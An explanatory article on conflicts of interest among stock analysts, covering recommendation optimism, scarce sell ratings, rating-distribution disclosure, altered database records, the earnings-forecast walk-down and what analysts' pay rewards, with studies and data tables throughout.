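Malmendier and Shanthikumar turned the mismatch into a score for each pair of statements:

score = recommendation optimism − 100 × (forecast − consensus forecast) ÷ share price

If an analyst's recommendation is one step above the consensus on the five-step scale, and her earnings forecast is below the consensus by 0.5% of the share price, her score is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The researchers classed every score above zero as strategic distortion.

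When an analyst's pair of statements about a company scored above zero, the next pair did too 62% of the time, compared with 49% after a score of zero or below. The figures were almost the same for affiliated analysts (63% and 50%) and unaffiliated ones (61% and 50%). Malmendier and Shanthikumar conclude that deliberate distortion is widespread and goes well beyond underwriting ties.

But a single score above the zero cutoff is almost no evidence that an analyst is dishonest. The median score was 0.02, and 56% of scores were positive. If recommendations and forecasts scattered at random around the consensus, about half of all scores would still be positive.

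The persistence is harder to dismiss as noise, but it need not mean dishonesty. The pattern hardly follows analysts from company to company, though one would expect it to if certain analysts were habitually dishonest or their brokers were just generous with buy ratings. An analyst with a positive score on one company had a 55% chance of a positive score on another, compared with 51% for an analyst without one. The cause of the mismatch therefore seems mostly specific to the particular company. It could be an incentive, such as a wish to keep that company's managers friendly, or a lasting, sincere belief that the share is cheap.

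Malmendier and Shanthikumar also report stronger persistence, 75% against 34%, when they match each forecast with the analyst's latest recommendation, however old. Some of this is automatic, because a buy rating counts twice if the analyst leaves it in place while she publishes two forecasts.

Unaffiliated analysts may have similar figures because they have other reasons to exaggerate. Francis and colleagues concluded that trading commissions are an especially important cause of over-optimistic forecasts, and every broker's analyst has some interest in those commissions. Equally, the score may reflect a good deal of honest disagreement. The difference between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts is better evidence of deliberate distortion than the score itself.

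### Did optimism win business?

If analysts exaggerate to win underwriting business, it should work at least some of the time. Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm (2003), in *Competing for Securities Underwriting Mandates*, looked for this in 16,625 American share and bond sales between December 1993 and June 2002. For each sale, they compared the winning bank with other active banks to see whether a bank was more likely to win if its analyst had been more favourable about the company than the other banks' analysts, or had recently upgraded it by more.

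Simply comparing analysts' optimism with their banks' success in winning business could mislead, because the fees at stake may influence how favourable an analyst is. The study therefore first predicted each analyst's optimism from factors such as her reputation and the bank's likely profits from the company. It then used this predicted optimism to estimate each bank's chance of winning the company's business, adjusting for the fact that banks choose which companies to cover.

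Ljungqvist and colleagues found no evidence that favourable recommendations or upgrades helped banks win underwriting work. By far the best predictor of which bank won was how much of the company's earlier share and bond sales it had handled. Past loans to the company also mattered, but somewhat less. Before share sales, more reputable analysts and banks were less aggressive in their recommendations. Ljungqvist and colleagues suggest that weaker banks were using up what reputation they had by publishing favourable research, and that the strategy failed. Commercial banks, which had more capital to offer, took market share from them.

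This is good evidence that a flattering rating was a poor way to win a new client. It is much weaker evidence that the ratings were sincere, since an analyst can exaggerate in the hope of winning business and fail. Favourable research may also help a bank keep its existing clients. If so, controlling for past relationships would hide part of the benefit, because earlier favourable research helped to build them. In some of Malmendier and Shanthikumar's tests, analysts at banks that kept more of their clients showed a larger mismatch between recommendations and forecasts.

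The study also misses much of the competition for IPOs, because a company that hasn't yet sold shares to the public has no recommendation to compare. Banks instead promised these companies future positive ratings. Spindler quotes the finance professor Jay Ritter, who said banks commonly told customers in writing when they would publish one. Many banks competing for health-care and technology IPOs even brought a draft of the research report.

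Some analysts seem to have punished companies that gave their underwriting business to other banks. According to Spindler, after the bank Piper Jaffray lost an underwriting deal with the computer maker eMachines, one of its analysts retaliated by giving the company negative ratings and renaming it "sucker.com". Sincere optimism doesn't explain such behavior, but a few anecdotes can't show how common it was.

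### Can conflicted research be useful?

Spindler accepts that banks traded favourable research for underwriting business. He argues that investors benefited from it.

His argument starts with the prospectus, the legal document that describes a company to buyers of its new shares. American law makes the company strictly liable for it, so the company may have to pay even for an honest mistake. Companies therefore say little in it about their prospects. But if good companies can't show investors that they are good, they get a poor price for their shares, and some may decide not to sell at all.

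The underwriter's analyst has access to what the bank learned while preparing the sale, and can write about the company's prospects afterwards. She is liable only for fraud, so lying is much riskier for her than making an honest mistake. A bank that promises favourable research therefore takes a risk for the company, and should be more willing to do so for companies it believes in. Spindler adds that the promise commits the bank to working harder for the company, and that competition over research may have helped companies get better terms from underwriters.

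He also doubts that these analysts could have fooled the market for long, because their reports disclosed their conflicts of interest. Analysts with banking ties earned well over 90% of research commissions, which would be unlikely if clients thought their work was worthless.

The weak point in Spindler's argument is that a buy rating is a useful signal only if bad companies don't get one too. In the SEC study of 317 IPOs, underwriters covered almost every company, and the coverage was overwhelmingly positive. Spindler could reply that the banks had already turned down the bad companies, but then investors could learn what they need from the decision to underwrite, and the buy rating would add very little.

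If Spindler is right, shares that underwriters' analysts recommend should do at least as well as those that other analysts recommend. In Michaely and Womack's IPO sample, the shares recommended by underwriters' analysts did much worse, even though his theory should fit IPOs best because investors know so little about the companies. The evidence fits his argument better for companies that are already listed, where Lin and McNichols found no such shortfall. Puckett (2004), in *Who Listens to Analysts*, found no bias in affiliated analysts' recommendations. Share prices reacted about equally to buys from affiliated and unaffiliated analysts, but fell significantly more after a hold or sell from an affiliated analyst.

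So an underwriter's analyst may well give useful information to readers who know how to interpret her recommendations. Large investors in Malmendier and Shanthikumar's data seem to have known how. Small investors took the recommendations at face value, and they probably had the fewest other ways to learn about the company.

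## Why are "sell" recommendations so rare?

A sell recommendation brings an analyst's employer little business, and it can anger both the company and the clients who own its shares. In most counts since the 1990s, sells have made up around one recommendation in twenty, except for a short period after the dot-com crash. Professional investors have adapted by treating a hold as a warning, but many small investors haven't.

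### Ratings from the 1990s to 2026

Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, counted the recommendations analysts issued on New York Stock Exchange companies from October 1993 to December 2002. Barber, Lehavy and colleagues (2006), in *Buys, holds, and sells*, used a broader sample of 463 brokers and over 12,000 companies from 1996 to mid-2003. Their main figures appear in the University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* (2004). For recent years, the data company FactSet counts the ratings in force on companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Its latest count is in Butters (2026), *Where Are Analysts Most Optimistic on Ratings for S&P 500 Companies*, and an earlier one is in FactSet (2021).

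| Date | Ratings counted | Buy | Hold | Sell | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–2002 | 121,130, New York Stock Exchange | 58.6% | 36.8% | 4.6% | Malmendier and Shanthikumar |
| Peak, around 2000 | 463 brokers, all companies | 74% | 24% | 2% | University of Michigan |
| June 2003 | Same | 42% | 41% | 17% | University of Michigan |
| Autumn 2021 | 10,537, S&P 500 | 56.9% | 36.8% | 6.2% | FactSet |
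| September 2023 | 11,062, S&P 500 | 54.4% | 40.0% | 5.6% | Butters |
| December 2025 | 12,696, S&P 500 | 57.5% | 37.7% | 4.8% | Butters |
| June 2026 | 12,840, S&P 500 | 59.4% | 35.7% | 4.9% | Butters |

(The holds for 2000 and 2003 are what remains after subtracting buys and sells.)

The share of sell ratings has fallen since June 2003, when it was 17%. The later rows cover only large companies, but that probably doesn't explain the drop, since sells made up just 4.2% of ratings on the 3,000 biggest American companies in 2026. The June 2026 figure works out at about 630 sell ratings, or a little over one per company in the index, compared with about 15 buys per company. Analysts have also become more favourable lately, with buys averaging 55.8% of ratings over the five years to June 2026, up from 52.0% over the five years to autumn 2021.

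### What a sell costs an analyst

A sell recommendation tends to produce fewer trades, and so fewer commissions, than a buy. Any client with money to invest can act on a buy, but a sell is useful mainly to clients who already own the share. Few others can profit from a fall, because they would have to sell short, which means borrowing a share, selling it, and hoping to buy it back for less before returning it. If the price rises instead, there is no limit to the loss.

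Clients who own the share may also dislike a public sell recommendation, since it can push down the price. Malmendier and Shanthikumar cite evidence that fund managers press analysts for good ratings on shares in their portfolios, and that companies' managers phone analysts to complain about low ratings and have "frozen out" some who gave them. An analyst who relies on those companies' managers for information risks losing it by giving a low rating.

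Sometimes the client belongs to the same financial group as the broker. Mola and Guidolin (2007), in *Affiliated Mutual Funds and Analyst Optimism*, studied recommendations from 1995 to 2003 by analysts whose group also ran mutual funds. When those funds held a share, the group's analysts were 16% more likely than others to upgrade it to strong buy. Some of this optimism was justified, since upgrades to strong buy from large research departments earned excess returns of 6.48% a year when the group's funds held the share, compared with 2.99% for upgrades by unaffiliated analysts. But selling short on the affiliated analysts' sell recommendations earned only 1.99% a year, compared with 3.87% for other analysts' sells, which is consistent with analysts holding back bad news about shares their colleagues owned.

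A hold rating provokes fewer complaints than a sell, and publishing no rating provokes fewer still. But an analyst who works for a company's underwriter can rarely avoid rating the stock, so a hold is often her safest way to express doubt.

Underwriting ties make sells rarer, but they can't be the main reason. Malmendier and Shanthikumar's count includes brokers that underwrote no shares or bonds at all between 1987 and 2002. (Their affiliated group here is broader than usual, and includes banks that had recently sold the company's bonds or would soon lead its next share sale.)

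| Analyst | Buy or strong buy | Hold | Sell or strong sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated | 72.0% | 25.7% | 2.3% |
| Unaffiliated | 57.5% | 37.8% | 4.8% |
| At a broker with no underwriting | 55.2% | 36.6% | 8.2% |

Even analysts with no underwriting business to protect issued nearly seven buys for every sell. Their employers still wanted trading commissions, and the analysts still needed company managers to take their calls. Many analysts had presumably also chosen to cover companies they liked.

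### How investors decode the scale

Stephen McClellan, a former analyst, said in Kiplinger's *Decoding Wall Street's Ratings* that readers "need a code book". He said a downgrade from buy to hold means a very strong sell, and an upgrade from sell to neutral means a strong buy.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar tested how investors actually read the scale, in work they later published as *Are small investors naive about incentives?* (2007). As in their study of forecasts, they used the size of each trade to separate large investors from small ones. They then worked out whether the buyer or the seller had started the trade. If the price was closer to what sellers were asking than to what buyers were bidding, they assumed that the buyer was the one in a hurry. For each company and day, they calculated:

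trade imbalance = (trades started by buyers − trades started by sellers) ÷ (trades started by either)

They subtracted the company's average imbalance for that year and divided by its standard deviation, the usual measure of how much a figure varies. Zero means normal trading, and a positive value means unusually heavy buying. The table covers unaffiliated analysts' recommendations from February 1994 to July 2001 and gives the average over the two trading days starting with the recommendation.

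| Recommendation | Large investors | Small investors |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | +0.112 | +0.243 |
| Buy | +0.011 | +0.134 |
| Hold | −0.091 | +0.007 |
| Sell | −0.118 | −0.139 |
| Strong sell | −0.103 | −0.105 |

Small investors took recommendations literally. Large investors read them as about one step lower on the scale. They bought after a strong buy, did nothing unusual after a buy, and sold after a hold. They discounted recommendations from affiliated analysts so much further that even a strong buy led to no unusual buying.

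These trades support the first half of McClellan's code but not the second. Large investors sold heavily when an analyst cut a share to hold (−0.150), but they didn't buy when an analyst raised one to hold (−0.016, indistinguishable from zero). They also sold about equally after holds from affiliated and unaffiliated analysts, even though Lin and McNichols had found that prices fell further after a hold from the lead underwriter.

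Even if small investors didn't know which analysts were affiliated, that wouldn't explain why they also took unaffiliated analysts' recommendations literally. Anyone who followed ratings could see that sells were extremely rare. Recommendations weren't reserved for professionals, either. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that about 78% of the brokers they could classify served both individuals and institutions. However, trade size is an imperfect guide to who is trading, because a fund that splits an order into small pieces will look like a small investor.

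Taking recommendations literally was costly, but it is hard to say how costly. Malmendier and Shanthikumar estimate that investors who followed affiliated analysts' advice did 17.8% worse than expected over the following year, while those who followed unaffiliated analysts did 4.5% worse. This probably exaggerates the losses, because the expected return was based partly on how the shares had done the year before, so shares that had risen sharply had to keep doing so to meet it. Among companies that had recently sold shares, following affiliated analysts' advice returned 11.5% over a year, before any adjustment for expected returns, and following unaffiliated analysts' advice returned 13.8%. Buying shares in every such company when it issued them returned 15.8%.

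Ratings are still useful to investors. Barber, Lehavy and Trueman (2010), in *Ratings Changes, Ratings Levels, and the Predictive Value of Analysts' Recommendations*, found that both the rating and the latest change to it helped predict returns. Among shares whose ratings had changed in the same way, those rated buy or strong buy did better than those rated hold or lower. Among shares with the same rating, recent upgrades did best and recent downgrades worst.

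### The duty to publish the distribution

The more often a broker gives a rating, the less a reader can learn from it. Suppose a broker covers 100 companies and ranks them honestly from best to worst. If it rates the top 80 a buy, a reader who sees a buy learns only that the company isn't in the bottom 20. The reader would learn much more if the broker rated only the top 30 a buy.

Since 2002, American brokers have had to give readers the figures needed for this adjustment. Rule 2711 of the National Association of Securities Dealers, the industry's self-regulatory body, required every research report to display the percentages of the broker's ratings that were buys, holds and sells. Regulators also hoped that brokers with very few sells would be embarrassed into issuing more.

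Barber and colleagues found that a broker's mix of ratings helped predict returns. Buys from the brokers that issued the fewest of them beat buys from the brokers that issued the most by 0.50 percentage points a month, or about 6 points a year. Downgrades to hold or sell were more useful to investors when they came from the most optimistic brokers, which rarely issued them. An investor who acted on those downgrades did 0.46 points a month better than one who acted on downgrades from the least optimistic brokers.

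The rule may also have made brokers more candid, but this is less certain. Buys had been falling since mid-2000 as share prices fell, but they fell much faster in the second half of 2002, when the rule took effect. In those six months, buys fell from 60% to 45% and sells rose from 5% to 14%. Reuven Lehavy, one of the researchers, thought the weak economy and falling market were partly responsible but that the rule had played an important role. The timing supports his view, but regulators were investigating the big banks in the same months and many brokers were moving from five-step to three-step scales, so it is hard to isolate the effect of disclosure. Brokers must still disclose their ratings, yet sells are back at about 5%, so disclosure alone evidently doesn't keep them common.

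### Reading one broker's table

William Blair, an American investment bank and broker, helped to manage SpaceX's share offering and then began to publish research on the company. Its SpaceX coverage carries this disclosure, dated 6 July 2026:

| Rating | Share of all companies covered | Investment-banking clients within that rating |
|---|---|---|
| Outperform (buy) | 73% | 13% |
| Market perform (hold) | 26% | 2% |
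| Underperform (sell) | 1% | 0% |

It is easy to misread the last column, which does not give the ratings of William Blair's clients. The 13% means that 13% of the companies rated outperform had paid the bank for investment-banking services in the past 12 months. To find out how the bank rates its clients, a reader has to combine the two columns. For every 100 companies covered:

clients rated outperform = 73 × 13% ≈ 9.5

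clients rated market perform = 26 × 2% ≈ 0.5

clients rated underperform = 1 × 0% = 0

About 10 in every 100 companies that William Blair rates are clients, and about 95% of those clients have its top rating, "outperform" (between 93% and 96%, allowing for rounding in the published figures). About 71% of the other 90 companies have the same rating. William Blair is therefore much more favourable to its clients, but it is also very favourable to companies that haven't recently paid it.

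William Blair's "outperform" rating means it expects a share to beat the broader market, generally the S&P 500, over the next 12 months. This makes the 73% figure harder to explain than if a buy rating meant only that the price should rise. But the bank may have chosen to cover companies it expects to do well, and the table doesn't show whether those expectations were right.

A reader also can't tell whether clients have better ratings because the bank flatters them or because it turns away companies it doesn't admire. The absence of clients among the companies rated underperform is also weak evidence of bias, because so few companies get that rating. If there were five, and one company in ten is a client, there would be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of the five was a client even if the bank were impartial.

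Ratings are also hard to compare between brokers because analysts partly grade on a curve. Bhattacharya, Shon and Zhang (2019) found in *Rating on a Curve* that analysts who cover a strong group of companies rate the best of them lower than they otherwise would, while those who cover a weak group rate the worst higher. Two brokers can therefore publish identical tables of ratings for companies of very different quality.

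The disclosures about SpaceX are more specific. William Blair says it managed or co-managed the company's offering, was paid by SpaceX in the past year, and expects to receive or seek more investment-banking fees within three months. Its analyst also estimated SpaceX's target market at $28 trillion, close to the figure MoffettNathanson called absurd. A small investor who reads to the end has ample warning, but can't learn from the disclosures how much less to trust the advice.

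### Altered records

Much of the research on recommendations depends on a single commercial database, I/B/E/S, whose records of past recommendations kept changing for years. Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston (2009), in *Rewriting History*, compared seven copies of it downloaded between 2000 and 2007. Between 1.6% and 21.7% of the records differed from one copy to the next, even within the period both copies covered, where they should have been identical.

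| Change from one copy to the next | Records affected, all comparisons |
|---|---|
| Recommendation altered, such as a buy turned into a hold | 15,828 |
| Record deleted | 131,413 |
| Record added | 74,214 |
| Analyst's name removed | 23,838 |

The database's owner, Thomson Financial, attributed the changes to mistakes in handling the data. It had also altered some old ratings at the request of brokers that had changed their rating scales. A rating from 1999 may therefore have been recoded years later, which makes it harder to measure how common sells used to be. Ljungqvist and colleagues had to reverse these alterations to recover the ratings analysts had originally published.

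These mistakes were not random, so they could bias researchers' results as well as blur them. Compared with the corrected 2007 records, the affected recommendations were too optimistic in the first three copies and too pessimistic in the next three. Recommendations far from the consensus were especially likely to change. In the two earliest copies, recommendations from the 12 firms that regulators later punished over conflicts of interest were also especially likely to change, which is a particular problem for studies of banking ties.

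The changes affected the size of standard results more than their direction. In the 2004 copy, shares rose by an average of 2.30% over the three days around an upgrade, compared with 3.02% in the 2007 copy. Older copies also made individual analysts' stock-picking skill look more persistent than it was. The three kinds of result that Ljungqvist and colleagues re-examined generally kept the same sign, but the team did not test every finding in the field.

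Michaely and Womack's IPO study is not affected by this problem, because its recommendations date from 1990 and 1991, before the I/B/E/S recommendation records begin in October 1993. Malmendier and Shanthikumar's study of large and small investors is more exposed. It uses I/B/E/S records up to the end of 2002 and appeared in September 2004, so they must have downloaded the data while the records were still unreliable. They left the first three months of records out of their main tests because those months contained implausibly many recommendations. The difference they found between large and small investors also appeared when they analysed each year separately, so it is probably not a product of bad records, but the exact percentages of buys and sells are less reliable.

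## Why do earnings forecasts start too high and end too low?

Analysts' forecasts of a company's annual earnings usually start too high and fall as the year goes on. Since the early 1990s, they have often ended slightly below what the company then reports, which lets it "beat expectations". This pattern is called the walk-down. Honest mistakes can explain much of the early optimism, but not why the last forecasts are too low. The most likely reason is that managers want a target they can beat and analysts want to stay on good terms with managers.

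### How to miss by eight cents and still beat

Suppose a company's shares cost $20, and it goes on to report earnings of $1.00 a share.

| When analysts publish | Consensus forecast | Forecast error | Error as % of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| After last year's results | $1.08 | +$0.08 | +0.40% |
| Middle of the year | $1.03 | +$0.03 | +0.15% |
| Just before the results | $0.98 | −$0.02 | −0.10% |

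News reports compare the $1.00 with the latest consensus, so the company has beaten expectations by two cents, even though it earned eight cents less than analysts expected at the start of the year. That eight-cent gap is large but realistic. *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) cites a 1998 *Business Week* article that put the usual starting gap for S&P 500 companies at 5% to 8%.

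The early optimism may be sincere, or it may come from selective coverage. Either way, it raises the company's share price and gives the analyst's broker a good story to tell clients who might trade.

During the year, the company's managers hint that the forecasts are too high. Analysts have good reason to listen, because managers know the company better and can stop returning analysts' calls. By cutting their forecasts, analysts avoid a large, embarrassing error. If they cut slightly too far, managers get a forecast they can beat.

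Richardson and colleagues cite Bartov, Givoly and Hayn (2002), who found that investors value companies more highly when they meet or beat the latest forecast, even if analysts had only recently lowered it. A second company might also start the year with a forecast of $1.08 and earn $1.00, but have a last forecast of $1.02. Both companies would fall eight cents short of the original forecast, but the one that beat its last forecast would tend to have the better share return. Skinner and Sloan (2002) found that share prices fall further after a miss than they rise after a beat of the same size, especially at fast-growing companies.

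People who sell shares just after the results gain most. Many executives can sell only then, because their companies ban them from trading in the weeks before an announcement. By 1997, 80% of companies had such blackout periods. Companies also tend to issue new shares in the weeks after their results. Ke and Yu (2006) point out in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts’ Access to Management* that high forecasts for the coming year help these sellers too. An executive who sells in February can benefit both from the company beating a low forecast for last year and from a high forecast for this year. The buyer overpays if the company's prospects don't justify the higher price.

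### Do companies and executives sell after a beat?

Richardson and colleagues studied forecasts from 1984 to 2001, using the median forecast for each company in each month before its annual results. In every part of the period, forecasts started too high and fell, but the typical forecast fell below the eventual result only from 1992 onward. It crossed that point about two months before the announcement in 1992–94, and about three months before in later years. The final gap was typically one cent a share.

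The timing fits a change in executives' incentives. Share options had become a much larger part of their pay, and in May 1991 the SEC changed a rule that had in effect made executives hold shares for six months after exercising an option. Most could then sell the shares immediately, so the share price just after results were announced mattered more to them. But many other things changed in the early 1990s, so the timing alone doesn't show that incentives were the cause.

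A better test is whether the pattern is stronger when executives are about to sell. Richardson and colleagues looked at quarterly forecasts and at share trades by directors and officers in the 20 trading days after each announcement.

| | Insiders were net sellers | Insiders were not net sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Company-quarters | 35,287 | 18,366 |
| Company met or beat the last forecast | 66% | 54% |
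| Company met or beat the last forecast after missing the first | 27% | 21% |

(The bottom row covers only quarters in which the first forecast was too high.)

The gap between 66% and 54% could have an innocent cause. Managers may sell because good results have pushed up the share price, without having done anything to lower the forecasts. Richardson and colleagues therefore also examined quarters that began with a forecast that was too high. Earnings in those quarters were worse than analysts had first expected, so a beat is harder to attribute to good results. After adjusting for the company's size, growth and profitability, they found that forecasts were 21% more likely to switch from too high to beatable when insiders later sold.

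Even this evidence doesn't prove that managers planned for the forecasts to end too low. Analysts may cut their forecasts too far by honest mistake, and managers may then sell shares when the results come out and the price jumps. Richardson and colleagues couldn't observe what managers told analysts, and not every later test has found that managers guide forecasts down further when they are selling.

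The switch was also less common than the phrase "earnings-guidance game" suggests. Companies met or beat the last forecast in about 62% of all quarters, but the first forecast had been too high in only about a fifth of those quarters. In most of the rest, the first forecast was probably already low enough to meet, perhaps because analysts had cut it earlier in the year.

The evidence is weaker for share sales by the company itself than for sales by insiders. A company that issued new shares worth 10% of its market value in the next quarter was 6% more likely to have had its forecasts switch from too high to too low. But when Richardson and colleagues tested each of 60 quarters separately and averaged the results, the link between new share issues and low forecasts was only marginally significant, with t-statistics of 1.7 to 2.0. The t-statistic for insider sales was as high as 10.3.

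### What analysts get in return

Ke and Yu asked what analysts gain by going along with managers. They compared each analyst's first and last forecasts of a company's annual earnings with the result, using 228,904 such pairs from 1983 to mid-2000. Each pair fits one of four patterns. (They counted a last forecast that was exactly right as low, because the company had met it.)

| First forecast, then last forecast | Example if the company earns $1.00 | Share of pairs |
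|---|---|---|
| High, then high | $1.08, then $1.03 | 34.3% |
| Low, then low | $0.95, then $0.98 | 30.6% |
| High, then low | $1.08, then $0.98 | 26.0% |
| Low, then high | $0.95, then $1.02 | 9.1% |

Only about a quarter of the pairs went from high to low, but that was nearly three times as many as went from low to high.

Analysts whose forecasts went from high to low were more accurate than the rest. On the scale from 0 to 100 that ranks analysts covering the same company, their last forecasts scored about 6.5 points higher, after adjusting for factors such as experience and how recently they had updated the forecast. A biased forecast can be more accurate if the analyst is better informed. An analyst who knows that earnings will be about $1.00 can forecast $0.98 and still be closer than an honest colleague who guesses $1.04. Ke and Yu suggest that managers give better information to analysts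 who give them the forecasts they want.

These analysts were also more likely to keep their jobs. Ke and Yu counted analysts as fired if they moved from a large broker to a small one or disappeared from the database, which 15% did in an average year. Among analysts who used the high-then-low pattern for 25 percentage points more of their companies, the rate was about one percentage point lower, after adjusting for their current accuracy. The effect is modest, and the measure of firing is crude, since nearly all of the 15% disappeared from the data and some of them may have left for better jobs.

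Both effects were about as strong at brokers with no investment-banking business as at investment banks, so underwriting can't be the whole explanation.

It is less clear that access to managers made these analysts accurate. Good analysts may simply notice bad news and cut their forecasts, while weaker ones leave old forecasts in place. Ke and Yu found that adjusting for the accuracy of the first forecast made no difference, which counts against this explanation, but a first forecast is a poor guide to how well an analyst follows later news. They also predicted that the advantage would be larger where insiders sold heavily and earnings were hard to predict, and it was slightly larger, at 7.6 points compared with 6.1 elsewhere. Most of the advantage therefore existed even where managers had no special reason to want a beatable forecast.

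Feng and McVay (2010) found that analysts who wanted to please managers gave earnings guidance more weight than its credibility and usefulness justified, particularly before share offerings. This made their forecasts less accurate, but their banks tended to win the underwriting business afterwards. Ljungqvist and colleagues had found no such reward for favourable recommendations, so managers may value a beatable forecast more than a flattering rating. The loss of accuracy need not contradict Ke and Yu, who made a different comparison. An analyst who accepts guidance uncritically may do better than one who ignores it and worse than one who corrects for its slant.

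### The retracted experiments

An experiment could settle some of these doubts, because the researcher can change analysts' incentives while holding everything else constant. Libby, Hunton and colleagues (2008), in *Relationship Incentives and the Optimistic/Pessimistic Pattern in Analysts' Forecasts*, claimed to have done this with 81 experienced analysts from two brokers. The analysts forecast earnings from a company's past results and its managers' guidance, either early or late in the quarter. Early forecasts were reportedly too high and late ones too low, and this pattern was stronger when the analysts had a good relationship with managers than when they only needed to be accurate. The analysts reportedly said they knew about the pattern and expected to benefit from it.

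These results are not usable evidence because the journal retracted the paper in September 2015, at the request of three of its four authors. The fourth, James Hunton, had gathered the data, and his former employer, Bentley University, had found that he committed scientific misconduct in two other articles. According to the *Retraction Statement* (2015), his co-authors concluded that they could not confirm the data were valid. Hunton maintained through his lawyer that the data were genuine, but said that nobody could verify them because the firm that supplied them no longer existed. Retraction Watch's *Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding* (2015) also lists the retraction of a related paper on how analysts adjust for biased guidance.

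LeCompte's *The Quarterly Earnings Forecast Walk-Down* still presents the findings to investors without mentioning the retraction. Without these experiments, the evidence that analysts knowingly lower their forecasts to please managers comes mostly from patterns in real forecasts, where motives are much harder to separate from circumstances.

### Could the walk-down be innocent?

Slow reactions to bad news could explain why forecasts fall, but not why they end too low. If a company's prospects worsen and analysts react to only part of the news at a time, their forecasts will fall steadily but should still be too high at the end. In the example, slow analysts might cut their forecast from $1.08 to $1.03 before the results, but they would have no reason to go below $1.00. Slow reactions therefore fit the 1980s better than the years since, because forecasts in the 1980s fell but did not typically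 end too low.

The walk-down may also happen because some companies are hard to predict. Bradshaw, Lee and Peterson (2016) link it to forecasting difficulty, and early optimism seems to be concentrated in such companies. UCLA Anderson Review's *How an Excess of Stock Analyst Optimism Lands on Companies Least Deserving* describes research by Grinblatt, Jostova and Philipov on 2,640 American companies from 1986 to 2016. Forecasts were about 50% too high for the fifth of companies where analysts were most optimistic, and less than 1% too high for the fifth where they were least optimistic. Almost all companies in severe financial distress started out in the group with the most optimistic forecasts.

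The difficulty of predicting earnings can explain why forecast errors are large and why they shrink as the year goes on. But difficulty alone should make forecasts wrong in both directions, so it can't explain why they start too high and end too low. It may matter because it lets other motives influence forecasts more. When nobody can be sure what a company will earn, an optimistic analyst is harder to contradict, and a manager's hints are more useful.

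A more technical defence is that analysts aim for the median outcome and not the mean. Suppose a company earns $1.10 in four years out of five and $0.60 in the fifth, when something goes badly wrong. Its mean earnings are:

(4 × $1.10 + $0.60) ÷ 5 = $1.00

An analyst who wants the smallest typical error should forecast the median, $1.10. She will be exactly right four times out of five, but her forecasts will be 10 cents too high on average. Gu and Wu (2003) are the usual source for this argument.

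Forecasting the median doesn't explain the walk-down, though, because results should then fall above and below forecasts about equally often, both early and late in the year. Richardson and colleagues used median errors, which a few disastrous years can't distort, and still found that forecasts were too high early in the year and too low at the end.

Forecasts can also be biased without any incentive. BYU, an American university, describes an experiment by its researcher Steve Glover in which more than 150 MBA students received the same background on a company and its past earnings. The students had nothing to gain from biased forecasts but made them anyway. Glover concluded that forecasts lean towards the share's recommendation and that most analysts don't do this on purpose. Most recommendations are buys, so this could explain some of the early optimism. But it would also make the last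 forecasts too high, whereas Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that affiliated analysts paired favourable recommendations with low forecasts shortly before the results.

### What Regulation Fair Disclosure changed

Until 2000, American managers could share important news with a few favoured analysts, for instance on conference calls closed to the public. Regulation Fair Disclosure, which took effect on 23 October 2000, banned companies from giving material information to selected people before everyone else. Information is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor's decision.

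The rule seems to have made favours to managers less rewarding. Ke and Yu cite Chen and Matsumoto (2006), who found that before the rule, analysts who upgraded a company's shares afterwards became more accurate than those who downgraded them. This advantage disappeared after the rule. Other research found that analysts received much less private information.

But managers can still privately tell analysts details that aren't material on their own, and a well-informed analyst may be able to combine them into something valuable. The rule also allows managers to lower expectations in public. Richardson and colleagues' data end in 2001, and Ke and Yu's end before the rule took effect, so neither dataset can show how much the rule reduced the walk-down.

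Even without private information, analysts can keep a forecast easy to beat by leaving good news out of it. Research described by Washington University in St. Louis found that analysts included positive news in the text of their reports and in their price targets but kept their earnings forecasts low. Clients who read the whole report learn the news, while other investors see only the forecast. According to the business publication CFO, brokers' reports to clients also explicitly predicted that companies would beat or miss the forecasts, and predictions of a beat were about 30% more common.

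Far more companies beat the consensus earnings forecast by a small amount than miss it by a small amount. In *Are Analyst Forecast Errors Really Kinky?*, Barth, Landsman and colleagues estimate that analysts are responsible for about 66% of this imbalance, which researchers have usually blamed on managers nudging up reported earnings. These analysts raised their earnings forecasts by less than the news justified, but in the same reports they revised their price targets or recommendations in the direction of the news.

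## What do analysts' careers reward?

Large investment banks pay analysts mainly for pleasing big investors and for covering companies that bring in underwriting fees. Accurate earnings forecasts do little to raise an analyst's bonus, though she can lose her job if her forecasts are very poor. In the 1980s and 1990s, optimistic forecasts also helped analysts, even those at small brokers that did hardly any underwriting, move to more prestigious employers.

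### What goes into the bonus

Few outsiders see what banks pay their analysts. *What Drives Sell-Side Analyst Compensation at High-Status Investment Banks?* (Groysberg, Healy and Maber, 2011) uses pay records from an unnamed leading investment bank for 1988 to 2005, covering about 34 analysts a year. In 2005 dollars, the median analyst earned about $398,000 in 1994, $1.15 million in 2001 and $647,500 in 2005. Nearly all of this swing came from bonuses, which made up 46% of total pay in 1990 and 84% in 2002. The bonus pool grew when share issues and trading boomed, but the bank didn't share the extra money evenly. In 1990 an analyst at the 90th percentile of pay earned 2.6 times as much as one at the 10th. By 2000 the ratio had risen to 6.1.

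Groysberg and his colleagues compared each analyst's pay with several measures of her work to find out who got the large bonuses. One was an annual poll by the magazine *Institutional Investor*, in which investors say which analysts have helped them most. The magazine names the top three and some runners-up in each industry All-Stars. Another was the *Wall Street Journal*'s annual list of the top five stock-pickers in each industry, which depends only on how their recommendations performed.

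| | Effect on pay, compared with other analysts | Effect on pay, compared with the same analyst in other years |
|---|---|---|
| All-Star in the poll | +61% | +16% |
| On the *Journal*'s list | +23% | +11% |
| Each $1 million of underwriting fees from companies she covers | +7% | +6% |
| Companies she covers are worth 10% more in total | about +2% | under +1% |
| More accurate earnings forecasts | none detected | none detected |

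The last column is the better guide to how much an achievement raises pay, because talented analysts may both win polls and be highly paid anyway. According to IESE Insight, a place in the poll can add hundreds of thousands of dollars to an analyst's pay. A 16% rise on 2005 median pay is about $100,000, though analysts who keep their place year after year may gain more.

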